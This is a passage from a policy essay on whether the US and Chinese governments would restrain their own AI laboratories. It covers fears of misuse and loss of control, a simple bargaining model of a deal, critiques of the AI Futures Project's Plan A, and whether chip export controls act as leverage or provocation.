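These agreements don't require either government to stop anyone in its own country from building AGI. A channel for incidents helps after something has gone wrong. Exchanging test methods could make companies more careful, but neither government has said that a failed test would block a release, let alone a training run. A rule on military decisions limits how armed forces use AI but doesn't restrict what laboratories train.

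### Why a government might police its own builders

A government might restrain its developers because it fears losing control of AI, misuse by criminals and terrorists, or the other country's lead, and each fear points to a different policy.

A government that fears losing control of AI has a reason to stop even its best laboratories, since an uncontrolled system would endanger the country that built it. The American and Chinese governments now talk about human control, but mostly in connection with weapons. Beijing does not appear to have publicly supported slowing AI development. Trump has called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements to watch, and has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

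Trump's remarks after Shenzhen were somewhat warmer. Frudd's Epoch Times article *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (2026) quotes him as saying that both leaders want "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He added that he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He would probably reject a halt short of superintelligence on those grounds, because investors have valued the leading companies on the expectation that their models will keep improving.

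Some Americans outside the administration, which would have to negotiate with Beijing, are more worried. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on 22 November about the danger of handing society over to AI. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than themselves. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

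Fear of misuse has more support in both capitals, and experts from both countries have worked out what to do about it. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run unofficial talks on AI and national security, and members of both delegations wrote the Brookings essays. Kyle Chan opens with three proposals:

- common safety guidelines for releasing models, so that criminals cannot simply switch to whichever country's models have the weaker safeguards
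- shared information about people who try to misuse AI, including their methods and example prompts
- emergency channels, which would help if a group attacked one country and made the attack seem to come from the other

The Chinese contributors largely agree with him but set limits. Qi Haotian wants cooperation to begin with small, separate steps, such as each country requiring its own companies to guard against chemical and biological misuse. But Qi insists that safety measures fit countries' development needs and avoid broad limits on the spread of AI capabilities.

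Zheng is more explicit, writing that the objective is "not to constrain each other's AI development" but to keep the most dangerous capabilities from non-state groups. He wants to avoid comprehensive technology denial, but he sees a useful precedent in the nuclear regime, which made governments regulate companies and individuals on their own territory. He would have the United Nations clarify what states must do to prevent AI misuse. He therefore accepts something like step 5 for criminals and terrorists but would not apply it to national laboratories.

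Michael O'Hanlon, an American contributor, doubts that such measures would be enough. Biological laboratories and computers don't need the large, distinctive sites that help inspectors verify arms control, and governments have never managed to build a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention. He expects these efforts to work only if the major powers act with shared purpose instead of using the technology against each other.

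Falling training costs could make the fear of misuse a stronger motive for a rival to take part. As long as training a dangerous model takes a vast cluster, criminals have to use a company's model, so a government can concentrate on who gets access. If a small group could train such a model on a few racks of chips, the government would also have to find and stop small developers. Beijing and Washington could each want to do that at home without trusting the other. Neither would have the same reason to stop a laboratory whose staff and customers it trusted, so this motive would not stop the largest projects.

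The easiest motive to find in Washington is fear of a Chinese lead. In April 2026 Bessent said that if the United States doesn't win in AI, "it's game over", according to Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. After Shenzhen, Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins". Bessent argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier, which would make fear of China a reason to speed up.

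Chinese leaders say less in public about an American lead, so outsiders such as Delaney have to guess how much they fear it. Beijing is willing to go short of Nvidia chips while its own industry grows, which suggests that it fears dependence on the United States. That is not quite the same as fearing superintelligence. Fear of the other's lead could persuade either government to restrain itself only as part of an exchange, in which each gives up some of its own progress to slow the other's.

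### Why each side dislikes the other's terms

The terms of such an exchange are hard to agree on because the United States is ahead of China. If both countries stopped training new models today, American companies would keep their lead in models and their much larger stock of chips. China would be agreeing to stay behind, which Beijing would see as containment.

If the two countries instead agreed on a ceiling somewhat above today's best models, American companies would reach it first and then wait while Chinese companies caught up. The United States would lose its lead in models. It could still run many more copies of them, but only if it kept its advantage in chips, and Beijing would have reason to ask for an end to the chip controls as well.

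Sharing methods strengthens Washington's objection. Under Plan A's open research, Chinese laboratories could read about American discoveries as soon as American competitors did. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump after the September summit: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He put the American lead at a year or more and said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Most tests put the lead below a year, so he may be asking China for concessions based on a larger lead than he has.

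A simple model shows how such beliefs can prevent an agreement. Suppose that without one, a single country will win the race, and call the value of winning 1. Washington thinks its chance of winning is w, and Beijing thinks its own chance is b. Racing also has a cost, which includes the risk that somebody loses control of AI. Call this cost c₁ for Washington and c₂ for Beijing. An agreement gives Washington a share s of the benefits and leaves Beijing 1 − s. Each government accepts if its share is at least as good as what it expects from racing:

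s ≥ w − c₁

1 − s ≥ b − c₂

Adding the two conditions gives the requirement for any agreement to exist:

w + b ≤ 1 + c₁ + c₂

Suppose Washington puts its chance of winning at 80 percent and Beijing puts its own at 40 percent. These estimates add up to 120 percent, so they cannot both be right. The two countries can agree only if the harm they expect from racing adds up to at least 20 percent of the benefits. An equal split is harder still, since Washington would accept half the benefits only if it expected harm equal to at least 30 percent of them. These numbers are invented, and the model assumes that both sides would keep their word. But the model shows why fear of losing control of AGI matters so much for a deal, since it raises the harm both countries expect from racing, while either side's confidence about winning makes agreement harder.

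### The dispute over Plan A

The AI Futures Project's scenario assumes that China will want a deal because it is falling behind. An online critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, doubts that Beijing would see things that way. The critic puts the American lead at about eight months and is unsure whether the lead will grow, whether it would be enough for dominance, and whether China would recognise the danger if it were enough. China leads in electric cars, batteries, industrial robots, power generation and many other industries. The critic finds it hard to believe that a rising, confident power would decide within a few years that it needed one of the most invasive agreements in history to avoid its downfall.

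One of the scenario's authors at the AI Futures Project conceded that the argument for why China would want a deal would be significantly weaker if China caught up, or did not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. He added that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, because the side falling behind generally does.

That is a fair point about each country separately, but a deal requires both to want it at the same time. While the United States is ahead, China may want an agreement that Trump sees no reason to give. If China overtook it, the United States might want the deal and China might refuse. Both would be more likely to want a deal at the same time if neither knew who was ahead, or if both feared the technology more than each other.

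The critic's other main objection is that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes between the two governments. In a 2031 episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president telephones Xi, the two bargain and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The critic points out that countries usually sign agreements to avoid settling disputes this way, and contrasts this with the World Trade Organization's system for resolving them.

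The gap is more serious because Plan A would leave each country able to destroy the other's newest data centres. Leaders would want to know what steps come before anyone uses that power. The critic suspects that Plan A leaves out a procedure because none could satisfy both countries. With only two members, nobody could break a tie, and neither government would gladly give a third country the deciding vote.

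The same AI Futures Project author replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. He argued that open research and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation even without one. The critic answered that the lack of structure would keep governments from signing, because the danger from AI is uncertain and spread over time, while the power to cripple each other's economies would be concrete from the first day. China might gain from destroying both countries' chips if its economy depended on them less. Radar can show that a rival has launched missiles, but officials judging whether an AI project had become dangerous would have to rely on experts who disagree.

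Plan A is right that a deal could be an improvement without fixed rules. But the critic is also right that neither side may be willing to sign a deal even if it would be an improvement, and this matters more for the argument about nonproliferation.

Another commenter thinks governments might join for the wrong reasons. Plan A would protect some private use of AI from monitoring, and he asks why China would agree to that instead of the same plan without the protection. A system that lets officials monitor most AI use in their own countries could attract governments that care little about superintelligence. This would make participation more likely, but the people living under the system would welcome it much less.

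### Denial as leverage or provocation

Export controls could help persuade China to negotiate. If American chips are much better than anything China can make, China has a reason to bargain for them and expects to do worse without a deal. Bessent made a similar claim in May, saying that Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead in AI.

Critics of the controls say they destroy the trust an agreement needs and push China to build its own chips, which removes the dependence that gave Washington leverage. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the November rule on remote access to chips. He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization, told Global Times that the United States should address the "negative factors" it had introduced.

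In the bargaining model, the leverage from the controls does not necessarily make a deal easier to reach. Suppose both governments believe that the controls raise Washington's chance of winning by 10 points and lower Beijing's by the same amount. The sum w + b does not change, so a deal is no easier to reach, though its terms will favour the United States more. The controls make a deal easier only if they lead an overconfident Beijing to lower its estimate of its own chances, or if they do harm that an agreement would end.

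Export controls can also make a deal harder if the two sides disagree about how well the controls work. Bessent said in November that China's chip industry was "probably many years behind", while Chinese state media describe the move to domestic chips as irreversible. If both governments believe their own accounts, the controls make Washington more confident without making Beijing less so.

For the controls to work as leverage, Washington must also be willing to lift some of them in exchange for Chinese safety commitments. If it uses them to stay ahead, as VOA describes the policy, it has little to offer, because lifting them would give up the lead. Beijing would then have no reason to expect relief, however strictly it policed its own laboratories. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement avoids this problem by stating in advance what a country must do to get chips.

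The evidence from 2026 does not clearly favour either side. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the H200s it can now buy under licence. That makes finished chips, or at least the H200, less useful for bargaining. Beijing might still want Nvidia's newer chips, high-bandwidth memory or lithography machines. Its objection to the remote access rule suggests that rented chips matter to it, although it would probably object to any new control.

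The November rule did not stop the talks. Three days after it came out, Xi called for cooperation on AI risks, which counts against the claim that new controls make all cooperation impossible. But Xi was hosting a regional summit and had other reasons to keep the meeting friendly, and he gave up little in what he agreed to. Nobody has yet tested whether the controls make Beijing more or less willing to make a larger concession, such as allowing foreign inspectors into its data centres.

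China's behaviour would help to distinguish the two claims. If denial gives Washington leverage, Chinese negotiators should ask for chips or equipment in the AI talks and offer limits on their own developers in return. They should offer more after Washington credibly tightens controls, and Chinese companies should buy heavily when it relaxes a rule. If denial is mainly a provocation, China should respond to new controls by cancelling meetings and refusing inspections, and its officials should cite the controls as the reason. China should also keep refusing the foreign chips Washington offers, as it has largely done with the H200.

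Spending on Chinese chip factories is a poor test of whether Beijing would take part, because a government would build them either way. As Huawei's output grows, the same offer of foreign chips will probably be worth less to Beijing each year.

The next useful test may come on 17 February 2027, when the remote access rule's grace period for existing data centres ends. Beijing could offer something on AI safety to keep that capacity, or it could let the new dialogue lapse in protest. But either response would be hard to interpret, because the two countries' trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027 and a new tariff dispute could affect everything else they discuss. Trump and Xi expect to meet again before the truce ends, at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
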